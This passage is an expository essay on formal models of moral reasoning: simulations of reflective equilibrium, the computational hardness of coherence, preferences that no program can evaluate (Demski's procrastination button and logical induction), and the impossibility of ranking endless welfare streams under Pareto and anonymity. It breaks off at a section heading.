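A consequentialist program needs a measure of how good outcomes are before it can start. Many moral philosophers start instead with the judgements people already hold. They look for principles that fit these judgements, and when a principle and a judgement clash, they revise one of them, continuing until principles and judgements agree. Nelson Goodman proposed this method for logic in the 1950s, and John Rawls named it **reflective equilibrium** in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It is now so common that some philosophers consider it unavoidable in ethics, as Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) note in *Reflective equilibrium*. Its critics include Richard Brandt, who complained that it seems only to reshuffle a person's initial prejudices.

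Such disputes are hard to settle while nobody says exactly which revisions the method requires. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun 2021) describes a version that a computer can run. Researchers have since run it hundreds of thousands of times and compared the results of step-by-step revision with the best possible result, a comparison that few idealized methods in ethics allow.

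### The model

A topic in the model is a finite list of sentences and their negations, with a fixed list of valid arguments showing which sentences follow from which. The agent's commitments are the sentences it accepts. They can't include both a sentence and its negation, but they may contradict each other less directly. The agent also has a theory, whose principles are a consistent set of sentences from the same list. The theory's content is everything that follows from these principles.

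Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, determine how good a combination of commitments and theory is. N is the number of sentences, not counting negations.

- Account measures how well the commitments match the theory's content. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply costs 1 point, and each sentence that the theory implies but the agent has not accepted costs 0.3. If the points add up to x, account is 1 − (x/N)².
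- Systematicity rewards theories that imply a lot from a few principles. With p principles and a content of c sentences, it is 1 − ((p − 1)/c)².
- Faithfulness measures how much of the starting point survives. Each initial commitment that the agent has dropped or reversed costs 1 point, while new commitments cost nothing. If the points add up to y, faithfulness is 1 − (y/N)².

The overall score is a weighted average of the three. A combination with the highest possible score is a global optimum. If its commitments also exactly match the content of its theory, it is a full equilibrium state.

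The agent improves its score in alternating steps. It first keeps its commitments fixed and adopts the theory with the highest score, then keeps the theory fixed and adopts the commitments with the highest score. If several options tie for the highest score, it keeps its current one if that is among them and otherwise chooses at random. It stops at a fixed point, where neither kind of step changes anything.

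Beisbart and colleagues illustrate the process with seven abstract sentences. To make the example concrete, let the sentences be these:

1. Always save as many lives as possible.
2. Never use a person merely as a means.
3. If two boats are sinking and you can reach only one, go to the one with more people.
4. It is right to push a man off a footbridge if his body will stop a trolley that would kill five.
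5. It is wrong to kill five people for organs that would save one.
6. It is wrong to kill one person for organs that would save five.
7. It is wrong to marry someone only for their money.

Sentence 1 implies 3, 4, 5 and the negation of 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6, 7 and the negation of 4. The agent initially accepts sentences 3 to 7, and the weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness. One possible run goes as follows, with scores calculated from the formulas:

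| Step | What the agent does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopts 2 and 3 as its theory | 0.9705 |
| 2 | Accepts 2, rejects 1 and 4 | 0.9867 |
| 3 | Drops 3 from the theory | 0.9908 |
| 4 | Stops accepting 3 | 0.9918 |

Two further steps change nothing, so the process ends. The agent has resolved the tension between approving of the footbridge killing and condemning the organ killing. But it has also given up its view about the boats, for a gain of 0.001, because a theory with one principle is tidier than one with two.

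The outcome depends on chance. At step 1, a theory consisting of sentences 1 and 7 would have scored just as well. An agent that happened to choose it would end up with sentence 1 as its only principle, and would favour both killings and have no view about marrying for money. Its final score would also be 0.9918, the highest score any combination can reach. The ideal therefore leaves open whether to push the man, and a faster computer could not settle the question.

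### Why the process stops

The agent makes only changes that raise its score, so it can never return to an earlier combination. Since there are finitely many combinations, it must eventually stop. This proof depends on the list of sentences being fixed. A later section covers reflection that never ends.

The global optima are also computable, because a program can find them by trying every combination. But the agent can accept, reject or take no view on each sentence, so N sentences allow 3^N sets of commitments. According to the *Summary* of the largest study of the model, a published reconstruction of Judith Jarvis Thomson's article on the trolley problem needs 25 sentences, which gives about 850 billion sets to consider each time the agent revises its commitments.

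A well-designed program can avoid most of this work when revising the commitments. Once the theory's content is known, each sentence adds its own points to the totals, so the program can handle the sentences one at a time. Revising the theory is harder. An argument with two premises constrains three sentences, its premises and its conclusion, and checking whether a theory is consistent with many such arguments can amount to a 3-SAT problem, which is NP-hard. The check is fast if every argument has only one premise.

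### How often the process finds the best state

A fixed point need not be a global optimum. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean 2024), the study just mentioned, explains why with a chessboard. Each row stands for a set of commitments and each column for a theory. The agent can see all of its current row or column and jump to the best square there, but it can't move diagonally. It may therefore get stuck on a square that is the best in its row and column but not the best on the board.

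In their first simulations, Beisbart and colleagues ran the seven-sentence example from 500 random starting points, and 95% of the runs ended at a global optimum. Three quarters of those optima were full equilibrium states. When they varied the weights instead, the figures were 88% and 65%.

Freivogel and Cacean tested the model much more widely. They compared the original model with a linear version, which does not square the penalties, and ran each with two kinds of search. The original search checks every theory or every set of commitments at each step. The local search lets the agent change its attitude to only one sentence at a time, which is closer to how people revise their views. With nine sentences, the local search has 19 options per step, while the original search may have to check 19,683.

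They used lists of 12, 14, 16 and 18 sentences, counting negations. For each length they generated 50 random sets of arguments and 20 random starting points, and they combined these with 36 settings of the weights. With four variants of the model, this makes 576,000 set-ups. Whenever a tie split the process into branches, they followed each branch, up to a limit of 400 per set-up. The results were:

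| Variant | Fixed points that are global optima | Global optima that the process reaches | Fixed points that are full equilibrium states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 49% | 9% |
| Linear | 73% | 33% | 23% |
| Original, local search | 33% | 27% | 5% |
| Linear, local search | 45% | 14% | 20% |

These percentages count each fixed point once per set-up, however many branches lead to it. Counting branches instead makes little difference except for the linear model with local search, where 54% of branches end at a global optimum and 48% at a full equilibrium state.

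The 95% from the first simulations was unusually high. At the three weight settings closest to those Beisbart and colleagues used, between 52% and 72% of branches in the original variant end at a global optimum. The seven-sentence example is tidy, with two strong principles and no argument that has more than one premise. Across all the weight settings, the share of the original variant's fixed points that are global optima ranges from 31% to 98%, and it tends to be highest when systematicity counts for much more than account.

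As the list of sentences gets longer, the share of fixed points that are global optima stays roughly level for the original search but falls for the local search. This is a problem for using the method on real moral questions, because long lists require the local search. One likely cause is that changing a single sentence achieves little when an argument needs two premises. Freivogel and Cacean warn against extrapolating from such short lists, but longer lists are hard to check because measuring the local search's success requires finding the global optima first.

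### What the best states are like

Full equilibrium states are rare mainly because few global optima qualify. Only 11.5% of global optima in the original model and 27.5% in the linear model are full equilibrium states. An agent with unlimited computing power would therefore do only slightly better on this measure than the 9% and 23% in the table.

In the linear model, every global optimum is a full equilibrium state if account has more weight than faithfulness. If faithfulness has more weight, the agent keeps all of its initial commitments in every global optimum, even if they contradict each other. So whether Brandt's complaint is fair to the linear model depends on the relative weights of account and faithfulness, which the method's advocates have never specified.

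The original model's results change more gradually with the weights, but the model also often leaves contradictions in place. When an agent's initial commitments are inconsistent, about half of the global optima (the best balances by the model's standard) still contain moral commitments that can't all be true.

In 62% of the original model's set-ups there is also more than one global optimum, as in the footbridge example. Brun and colleagues describe a study in which Freivogel used the model to test whether reflection leads people to agree. Agents with different starting points seldom reached the same final view, although their views moved closer together and contradicted each other less often than at the start. Freivogel concludes that several incompatible views may be justified, so the lack of a single answer may reflect the nature of justification rather than a defect in the method.

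Fixing the list of sentences in advance may make agreement look too easy. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models agents who meet new cases one at a time. When an intuition conflicts with a principle, an agent can ignore the intuition, put the case aside, change the principle, or apply the principle less strictly. The method has no rule for choosing among these responses, so agents who start with the same principle and intuitions can end up with different principles, even under assumptions chosen to make equilibrium easy to reach.

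### Coherence as a network of constraints

An older and simpler model, from Thagard and Verbeurgt's *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (1997), has no separate theory and represents a set of beliefs as a network. A positive constraint links two elements that fit together, such as a moral principle and a judgement it justifies, and a negative constraint links two that conflict. Each constraint has a weight, and the task is to accept some elements and reject the rest so that the satisfied constraints have the greatest total weight. A positive constraint is satisfied if both elements are accepted or both are rejected, and a negative constraint if one is accepted and the other rejected. Thagard and Verbeurgt apply this definition of coherence to ethics, law, perception and much else.

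They prove that finding the most coherent division is NP-hard. The proof uses MAX-CUT, the problem of the official with the two refugee camps. If each refugee becomes a judgement and each hostile pair a negative constraint, the most coherent division into accepted and rejected judgements is also the best division into camps. A fast program for coherence would therefore also solve MAX-CUT quickly. Even a network of 100 elements has about 10^30 possible divisions, too many to check one by one.

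Thagard and Verbeurgt discuss several faster methods. One takes the elements in some order and places each on the side that satisfies more weight, but the result can depend heavily on the order. Another starts with a random division and keeps moving whichever element improves the score most, until no move helps. A third uses an artificial neural network, which has no guarantee but settled in fewer than 200 rounds on networks of more than 150 propositions. They also show that the Goemans–Williamson method for MAX-CUT works for coherence, with the same guarantee of about 87.8% of the best score. In their tests, the neural network found equally good divisions.

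Under this definition, swapping all the accepted and rejected elements leaves every satisfied constraint satisfied, so the opposite of a maximally coherent set of beliefs is also maximally coherent. Van Rooij and Wright argue in *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence* that this makes people as justified in believing any statement as in believing its negation. Something outside the network has to break the symmetry. In *Coherence*, Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025) set out two ways to do this, both based on suggestions by Thagard and Verbeurgt. One is to fix certain elements as accepted, and the other is to give them extra weight, so that the agent can still reject them if they fit badly with everything else. This seems reasonable for observations, but in ethics it means deciding in advance which moral judgements deserve special treatment.

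Even after that decision, ties can remain. Huntsman (2025), in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, used language models to extract propositions from texts and rate how well they fit together. One of the texts was Thucydides' Melian Dialogue, in which Athens demands the surrender of a neutral island. In a network of 20 propositions from it, two of the most coherent divisions have the same score, but one puts "Fairness and justice are crucial in conflict" on the same side as the Athenian claim that power determines right, and the other puts them on opposite sides.

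### A close score with the opposite verdict

A guarantee of 87.8% sounds reassuring, but it concerns the score and not the verdicts. Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator and three patients who need it. Judgement A is that the ventilator should go to the patient who arrived first, B that it should go to the youngest, and C that it should go to the patient most likely to survive. These are three different people, so the judgements conflict pairwise. The conflict between A and B has weight 10, the conflict between B and C also has weight 10, and the conflict between A and C has weight 9. The hospital has already rejected A. The remaining options are:

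| Accepted | Conflicts resolved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| B only | A–B and B–C | 20 |
| C only | A–C and B–C | 19 |
| B and C | A–B and A–C | 19 |
| Neither | None | 0 |

Accepting C alone achieves 95% of the best score, well above the guarantee, and reverses both open verdicts, so a different patient gets the ventilator. Accepting both B and C scores just as well, although it assigns one ventilator to two people.

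In larger networks, two divisions can have even closer scores but disagree on many more verdicts. Suppose 50 further judgements depend on B and another 50 on C, each through a positive constraint of weight 100. The best division accepts B and its 50 dependants and scores 10,020. Accepting C and its dependants instead scores 10,019. The scores differ by about 0.01%, yet all 102 open verdicts are reversed. If P ≠ NP, no fast procedure can rule out such reversals in general, because van Rooij and colleagues' result about closeness in content applies to coherence.

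A consequentialist has less reason to worry about this, because a plan that achieves 95% of the best plan's welfare gives people most of the benefit, even if the two plans look nothing alike. A coherence score measures only how well judgements fit together, so a set of judgements with 95% of the best score can still differ from the best set on who should get a ventilator.

A defender of coherence could answer that if two sets of judgements fit together almost equally well, they are almost equally justified, so it hardly matters which one a program finds. This is plausible if justification comes in degrees, a possibility that Freivogel and Cacean also raise. But the hospital could then choose either patient, because it could accept any set that is nearly as coherent as the best. If it had to accept the most coherent set, it would have to choose the youngest patient.

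The hospital would also have trouble finding out how close its program had come to the best score. Thagard and Verbeurgt point out that the best score is usually unknown, and suggest comparing the program's score with the total weight of all the constraints. Here the total is 29, so a score of 19 must be at least about 66% of the best. This estimate is safe but much lower than the true figure of 95%, and it doesn't show which verdicts would change.

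### Whether a heuristic changes the theory

Thagard and Verbeurgt intended their model partly as psychology and hoped that fast approximations could explain how people manage to be coherent. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that such explanations fail. Suppose a psychologist claims that a mental capacity computes a function f, finds that f is NP-hard, and adds that people use a fast heuristic H. H computes a different function, f_H, whose outputs differ from those of f for some inputs. The psychologist's two claims therefore predict different responses to those inputs, so at least one of the claims is false however people respond.

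Allowing H a finite number of mistakes doesn't help. As the first section explained, and as Van Rooij and colleagues prove in a lemma, if P ≠ NP, a fast heuristic for an NP-hard function errs on infinitely many inputs. Those inputs can still be rare, since a heuristic that failed on only one input in a billion would still fail on infinitely many.

Another defence is that H gives the right answer for every input that people meet. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that the psychologist has then replaced f with a narrower function, and must say which inputs it covers and why. Using several fast heuristics does not help either. If, for every input, at least one of ten found the most coherent division, a program could run all ten, calculate the score of each answer and take the highest. That would solve the problem quickly for every input, which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

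Van Rooij and colleagues treat normative questions as a separate matter, and the main step of their argument does not carry over to moral theories. A conflict between f and H counts against a psychological theory because such a theory has to match what people do, but a moral theory does not have to. If a utilitarian's shortcut selects a worse act than f would, she can call that a mistake and use Bales's distinction between a criterion and a decision procedure to keep f as the criterion. The infinite list of errors then shows how unreliable her shortcut might be, but not that utilitarianism is false.

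The claim that H computes a different function does carry over. A hospital that installs a program with an 87.8% guarantee has installed f_H, even if the manual describes it differently. Whether f_H is also the hospital's moral theory depends on how the staff treat the results. If they regard maximal coherence as the standard, a colleague who finds a division with a higher score has shown that the program was wrong. But f_H has become their theory if they regard whatever the program recommends as right, since the program then cannot be wrong. Smith's Liz and Ned differed in the same way.

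The psychological argument applies more directly to the view that ordinary people's moral beliefs are mostly justified because they are maximally coherent, since that view is about the beliefs people actually have. If people form these beliefs with fast heuristics, defenders of the view need evidence that the heuristics usually find the most coherent set in the situations people face, and a guarantee about scores doesn't provide it.

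For reflective equilibrium, the answer depends on what the process is for. Beisbart and colleagues distinguish two views. Under consequentialism about the method, the rules for revising commitments and theories are only a means of reaching a state that scores well. The 24% of the original variant's fixed points that are not global optima are then failures, and anyone who finds better rules should adopt them. Under proceduralism, a person's moral views are justified because she followed the right rules, wherever they led. A proceduralist has no reason to count those fixed points as failures, but she also can't defend the local search as an approximation of the original one, because she recognizes no independent target for both. For her, the two searches are different accounts of what makes a moral view justified, and the same person, starting from the same judgements, could be justified in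 pushing the man according to one and not the other.

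## A simple preference that no program can evaluate

Finding the best plan or the most coherent set of judgements is hard mainly because the search takes too long. But no program can evaluate certain preferences, however long it runs, and some of these preferences are simple. Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) gives an example known as the procrastination paradox.

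An agent that lives forever has a button. Pressing it on any day is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. The agent loses nothing by waiting one more day, but if it waits every day, it gets −10. A promise with no deadline has the same structure. A government that promises to return stolen land without saying when does not break its promise on any particular day, but it does break it if it never returns the land.

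### The history without a press

We can write a history as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for each day the agent presses the button and a 0 for every other day. No program can read the whole string, but suppose it can look up any day. The obvious program searches for a 1 and prints 10 when it finds one, but it searches forever on the history 000…

No program can always stop and print a number within 1 of the true value. Suppose one could. Given the history 000…, which is worth −10, it would have to print −9 or less. It would do so after looking up only finitely many days, say none later than day 5,000. If it were then given the history whose only 1 is on day 5,001, it would read the same zeros, follow the same steps and print the same number, although this history is worth 10. The same argument rules out every margin of error below 10. A margin of exactly 10 is easy to achieve, because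 a program can print 0 without looking at the history.

A more compact description does not help. If the program receives the code of the machine that controls the button, it must determine whether that machine ever presses the button, which is the halting problem. The value is still computable in the limit, as is the answer to the halting problem.

### Why computable values must be continuous

A utility function U on histories is **continuous** if, for every history h and every ε > 0, there is a day k such that every history matching h up to day k has a value within ε of U(h). In other words, for any margin of error, finitely many days of a history are enough to determine its value to within that margin.

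Every utility function that is computable to any precision is continuous. To prove this, suppose a program computes U(h) to within ε/2. It prints some number q after looking up finitely many days of h, the latest of which is day k. The program also prints q for any other history that matches h up to day k. The utilities of both histories are within ε/2 of q, so they are within ε of each other.

The button preference violates continuity at only one history, 000…, but that is enough to prevent any program from evaluating it. Demski notes that the St Petersburg game raises a similar problem. In this game, a prize doubles each time a coin lands heads, and the player collects it at the first tails. After any run of heads, the eventual prize can still exceed any given limit.

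Discounted welfare, with a fixed limit on welfare per step, is continuous, and the cut-off bound for consequentialist planning gives the day k explicitly. Any computable utility function has a similar cut-off if only finitely many things can happen each day. For every ε there is a day H, the same for all histories, after which nothing can change the value by more than ε. If there were no such day, then for every k some pair of histories would match up to day k and differ in value by more than ε. Infinitely many of these pairs would share a first day, infinitely many of those would share a second day, and so on. The utility function would then be discontinuous at the history built up in this way.

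This has a moral drawback, because someone with a computable utility function over endless histories must accept that for any amount she names, however small, there is a date after which all atrocities and rescues combined matter less than that amount. She doesn't have to use a discount factor, but the weight she gives the distant future must still shrink toward zero.

### Values for events instead of worlds

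Demski uses the button example to argue against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, an agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe, its preferences are a utility function that gives each configuration a number, and a program can compute that function. The last assumption seems natural because an agent apparently has to be able to compute its utility function to use it in calculations.

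Demski keeps expected utility but drops the utility function on whole worlds. He uses a framework developed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns probabilities and values to events, such as "I press the button on day 3" or "I never press it". The agent can combine events using "and", "or" and "not", but no event has to describe the world completely.

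The values do have to fit together. If an event E can happen in two incompatible ways, A and B, then

V(E) = (P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)) / P(E),

where P is probability and V is value. The value of E is therefore the average of the values of A and B, weighted by their probabilities. On the reductive view, an agent would derive V(E) from the values of all the worlds in which E happens. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework it can start from whichever events it finds easiest to judge, as long as the results satisfy the equation.

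Suppose an observer is watching someone else's button and gives a probability of 0.8 × 2^−t to a first press on day t. That is 40% for day 1, 20% for day 2, 10% for day 3 and so on, which adds up to 80%. The other 20% goes to "never". After n days without a press, the probability that one will still come is

0.8 × 2^−n / (0.8 × 2^−n + 0.2) = 4/(4 + 2^n).

If this probability is p, the expected value is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10:

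| Days without a press | Probability of a press later | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 6 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 3.33 |
| 2 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 33.3% | −3.33 |
| 4 | 20% | −6 |
| 10 | 0.4% | −9.92 |

These values are coherent. At the start, the observer sees a 40% chance of a press on day 1, which is worth 10, and a 60% chance of no press that day, after which the expected value is 3.33. The weighted average is 6, as in the first row.

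No program can compute the underlying function on histories, but each update takes only a few steps of arithmetic because the observer averages over the possibilities and never has to find the value of a particular endless history. The 20% probability of "never" is an assumption that no observation could confirm. If the observer controlled the button and had these expectations, it would press at once, since a certain 10 is better than an expected 3.33.

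### A random program at the button

Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the theory of rational agents, replied that this example is unusually convenient. She asked how often an agent that cannot compute the underlying function can still compute all the expectations it needs, and gave an example in which it cannot compute them.

Before day 1, a machine chooses a random program by flipping a fair coin for each bit. It then runs the program one step a day and presses the button if the program stops. Anyone with a coin and a laptop can quickly simulate this process for any number of days. But the probability that the machine ever presses the button is the probability that a random program stops, which is called Chaitin's constant, after the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, and usually written Ω. The button's expected value is 20Ω − 10.

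Ω is defined for programming languages in which no complete program is the beginning of another. If flips of a fair coin choose the bits, they produce any given program of n bits with probability 2^−n, and Ω is the sum of these probabilities for all programs that stop.

We can approach Ω from below. In round n, we run every program of up to n bits for n steps and add up the probabilities of those that have stopped. If one program of 3 bits and two of 5 bits have stopped, the total is 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32, or about 0.19. The total never falls, and it gets as close to Ω as we like, because the sum eventually includes every program that stops. But we don't know how much is missing. If a 2-bit program is still running after a billion steps, it may later add 0.25 or nothing.

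No general method can bound the missing part as tightly as we like. Suppose we knew a number q such that Ω lies between q and q + 2^−100. We could run all programs in parallel until the total probability of those that had stopped reached q, leaving less than 2^−100 missing. Every program of up to 100 bits has a probability of at least 2^−100, so any of them still running would never stop. If we could do the same for every length, we could solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So although Ω is computable in the limit, no program can compute it to whatever precision we choose.

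This affects every update the observer makes. If Ω_n is the probability that a random program stops within n steps, then after n days without a press, the probability of a later press is (Ω − Ω_n)/(1 − Ω_n). A program can compute Ω_n exactly, but not Ω. An agent also cannot always choose an act that is at most ε worse than the best. If it could always do this when choosing between the button and a guaranteed payment, it could vary the payment and use its choices to locate Ω.

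In the first example, the probability of a press after day n is 0.8 × 2^−n, so the observer can work out the day after which presses hardly matter. In Kosoy's example, this probability also falls towards zero, but no program can determine when it becomes small enough to ignore. Her reply does not undermine Demski's first calculation, but it shows that assigning values to events is not enough to make expectations computable.

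### Betting on unproved statements

An agent that can't compute Ω might still have reasonable beliefs about it. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow such beliefs, because a perfectly coherent reasoner is already certain of everything that follows from its axioms. Demski therefore prefers the framework in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which is designed for reasoners who are uncertain about mathematics.

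*Logical Induction* treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. Each day a slow search for proofs may settle more statements, the reasoner posts new prices, and traders buy or sell at those prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit, where "possible" means compatible with what the search has proved so far. A reasoner is a **logical inductor** if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can exploit the market.

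Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the search proves the statement on day 10, the trader has risked $5 by then and makes 50 cents every day afterwards. This reasoner is therefore not a logical inductor.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can be a logical inductor. Their program combines more and more polynomial-time traders into one, and each day it looks for prices at which this combined trader can make almost no money. They also prove that every logical inductor's probabilities converge. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40, sell at 60 and repeat forever at little risk. In the limit, the probabilities are fully coherent, with 1 for every provable statement and 0 for every refutable one. A logical inductor also learns patterns long before it can check them. If no fast method predicts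 remote digits of π, it eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to the claim that such a digit is a 7.

These guarantees apply only in the long run. Someone could set all of a logical inductor's probabilities to zero on day 23, and it would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that no program can calculate how long it will take for the probability of a provable statement to get close to 1. They describe their algorithm as impractical. An agent that has to decide on a particular day therefore has no guarantee that its beliefs on that day are any good.

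Some programs never stop, although no proof from the reasoner's axioms can show this. The probability that a logical inductor gives to such a program stopping converges to a number above zero. If the price of "this program stops" fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share when it dropped below 50 cents, another when it dropped below 25 cents, and so on. The trader would spend at most $1 in total and collect an unlimited number of shares, and no proof could rule out that each would pay $1. The logical inductor therefore continues to give some probability to the program stopping eventually, but it learns not to expect this within any number of steps that it can compute.

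### Why the agent may postpone forever

An agent that uses logical induction presses the original button, because pressing is worth 10 for certain and waiting is worth less if the agent has any doubt that it will press later. Demski warns, however, that such an agent could postpone pressing forever if waiting had a real benefit.

Suppose pressing is worth 10 until a certain program stops and 3,000 from then on, while never pressing is still worth −10. The program never stops, but the agent cannot prove this from its axioms, and its probability that the program will stop settles at 1%. The plan of waiting for the program to stop and then pressing has an expected value of 0.01 × 3,000 − 0.99 × 10 = 20.1, which is more than 10, so the agent waits. The calculation is the same every day, so the agent never presses and ends up with −10. Every logical inductor's probability that the program will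 stop converges to something above zero, so for each one there is a prize large enough to keep it waiting once its beliefs have settled.

Demski points out that an agent can coherently believe it will stop procrastinating even if it never does. He compares this to believing in nonstandard numbers, which are larger than 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number but satisfy the same axioms of arithmetic. No proof from the axioms rules out a world in which the program stops after a nonstandard number of steps. A trader who bets that the program will never stop therefore never reaches a day on which the bet is certain to pay. Demski accepts that people might strongly object if a system they built behaved this way, and leaves open what feedback would correct it.

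The example also shows that coherence alone is too weak a standard for such an agent. The agent gives "I never press the button" a value of −10 and never presses it, yet it has broken no rule of coherence. We can say that it went wrong only by looking at the whole history, which Demski wanted to avoid. In Bales's terms, logical induction can replace the utility function as part of a decision procedure, but the criterion still has to distinguish histories in which the agent presses the button from the one in which it never does.

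### Does anyone need uncomputable values?

Kosoy is not convinced that anyone does. She distrusts generalizing for its own sake and thinks researchers should first understand agents with computable utility functions, which they are far from doing. She also argues that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework needs more detail before an agent can use it to decide what to do. Its advocates would have to specify the language in which the agent describes events and how the agent updates the values of those events, then prove that the resulting agent behaves well.

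Demski later conceded that he had conflated three points. The first is that an agent can have beliefs about events without a set of complete worlds. The second is that it can value events directly. The third is that, if it does, an uncomputable function on worlds looks less strange. Someone could accept the first two points and still insist that values be computable.

The simplest computable substitute for the button preference sets a deadline, so that a press by day H is worth 10 and anything else is worth −10. However late H is, this substitute is off by 20 when the first press comes on day H + 1, so it has no useful approximation guarantee. No computable substitute can keep its error within a bound smaller than 10 on every history.

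A deadline may lower the expected value very little. With the probabilities in the table, a deadline on day 10 lowers it by only about 0.016. With Kosoy's random program, some deadline would lower it just as little, but no general method can find a suitable deadline for every margin of error. Whether a deadline closely approximates the original preference or replaces it with a different one therefore depends on what the agent knows about late presses.

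The difficulty also disappears if every history ends, even at an unknown date, and the end is marked, because a program can then read until it finds either a press or the end. Most people who say "some day" probably mean "before I die", which is a deadline. Only someone who gives weight to endless futures needs the uncomputable version.

Some people may well have a preference that no program can evaluate. A person can want humanity never to commit another genocide, with no date after which it would matter less, while knowing that nobody could ever confirm that her wish had come true. No program can evaluate this preference, but that is no evidence that she lacks it. A finite record of her choices couldn't show that she has it either, because a computable preference with a sufficiently distant deadline would explain any such record equally well.

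## Ranking futures that never end

The button preference is easy to state, even though no program can evaluate it. But a consequentialist who counts every generation equally in an endless future needs a ranking of futures that nobody can even write down.

We can represent a future as an endless list of welfare levels, one for each generation. Adding up the list doesn't work, because 1,1,1,… and 2,2,2,… both have an infinite sum, although the second is better for everyone. Economists therefore look for a ranking instead of a total, and they make two demands of it:

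- **Pareto**: if one future is at least as good as another for every generation, and better for at least one, it is better.
- **Anonymity**: swapping the welfare levels of two generations makes a future neither better nor worse.

We can reorder any finite number of generations by repeating such swaps. The idea behind anonymity goes back at least to 1928, when Frank Ramsey wrote that preferring one generation to another arises "merely from the weakness of the imagination" (quoted in Zame 2007, *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*). The ranking should also be transitive, and it should be complete, meaning that of any two futures, either one is better or they are equally good. Ranking futures by total welfare meets all these conditions if the number of generations is fixed and finite.

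### No number for each future

Anonymity makes the futures 1,0,0,0,… and 0,1,0,0,… and 0,0,1,0,… and so on equally good, so a measure of value must give them all the same number. Successive futures in this list match the future of all zeros for longer and longer, so a continuous measure must give all zeros that number too. But Pareto makes every future in the list better than all zeros, so no continuous measure can satisfy both anonymity and Pareto. Since computable values must be continuous, no program can compute, to arbitrary precision, a measure that satisfies both.

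Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, reached the stronger result that continuity fails even if two futures count as close only when every generation has nearly the same welfare in both.

In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no assignment of real numbers to futures, continuous or not, meets both demands. To see why, let q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on be a list of all the fractions between 0 and 1. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let A(r) be the future in which generation n has welfare 1 if qₙ is less than r, and 0 otherwise. Let B(r) be the same future with one more generation raised from 0 to 1. By Pareto, B(r) must have a higher number than A(r), so there is a gap between the two numbers.

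Take a larger real number s. Infinitely many generations have welfare 1 in A(s) but 0 in A(r). We can swap the extra 1 in B(r) to one of these generations, and A(s) is still better for the rest of them. So B(r) has a lower number than A(s), and the gap for r lies entirely below the gap for s. Every gap contains a fraction, and no two gaps share one. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so there can't be a gap for every r.

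### A ranking that exists but cannot be written down

A ranking can exist without a numerical measure. Alphabetical order, for example, ranks words without scoring them. Svensson (1980), in *Equity Among Generations*, proved that a complete ranking meeting both demands exists. He began with a partial ranking that places one future above another if some finite reordering of the first is Pareto-better than the second. This leaves many pairs open, including 1,0,1,0,… and 0,1,0,1,…. A lemma by Edward Szpilrajn guarantees that all the open pairs can be decided without contradiction, but it doesn't provide a rule for deciding them.

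Its proof uses the **axiom of choice**, which states that for any collection of non-empty sets, there is a function that picks one member from each. The axiom is unnecessary when we can give a rule for picking. Suppose we put two futures in the same family if they differ in only finitely many generations. In the family of futures that end in zeros forever, we can pick the future that is all zeros. But in the family of a future produced by endless coin tosses, there is no obvious member to pick. The axiom implies that a selection from all the families exists anyway. Most mathematicians accept the axiom, but they call an object non-constructible if its existence depends on the axiom in this way.

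Zame showed that Svensson could not have avoided the axiom of choice. In the simplest version of his argument, separate fair coin tosses assign a 0 or 1 to each generation in two futures, x and y. Suppose that the event "x is better than y" has a probability. Anonymity implies that reordering finitely many generations does not affect whether the event occurs, so by the Hewitt–Savage law, a theorem of probability, its probability is 0 or 1. By symmetry, "y is better than x" has the same probability. They can't both be 1, so both are 0, and x and y are equally good with probability 1.

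There must then be some future y that is exactly as good as almost every x. If we reverse the first coin toss in x, the result is just as random as before, so it too is almost always exactly as good as y. The two versions of x would then be equally good, which contradicts Pareto because they differ in only one generation. The event is therefore non-measurable, meaning that it has no probability.

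In 1970, Robert Solovay described a mathematical universe in which every set of real numbers is measurable. The standard axioms of set theory hold there, except for the axiom of choice. Dependent choice, a weaker form of that axiom that allows an endless series of choices made one after another, also holds. Zame notes that dependent choice is enough for almost all of economics and classical analysis. The ranking does not exist in Solovay's universe, so no one can prove from these axioms that it exists.

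Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar conclusion with a different proof. He uses each endless list of dates to define two futures. In the first, welfare is 1 from the first date to the second, 0 until the third, 1 until the fourth and so on. In the second, the good and bad periods after the first date are reversed. Lauwers sorts the lists into two classes by whether the ranking puts the second future higher. He proves that deleting dates from a list can always produce one in the opposite class. No sorting of this kind exists in Solovay's universe either. *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (2020) adds that the ranking needs strictly more of the axiom of choice than the sets in Zame's and Lauwers's proofs do.

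Zame proves that no one can prove from the standard axioms, even with the full axiom of choice, that a particular formula defines a ranking that meets both demands. A formula might still define one. Some formula does if every set comes from a step-by-step construction that Kurt Gödel described, but the standard axioms don't settle whether every set does.

### Why there is nothing to approximate

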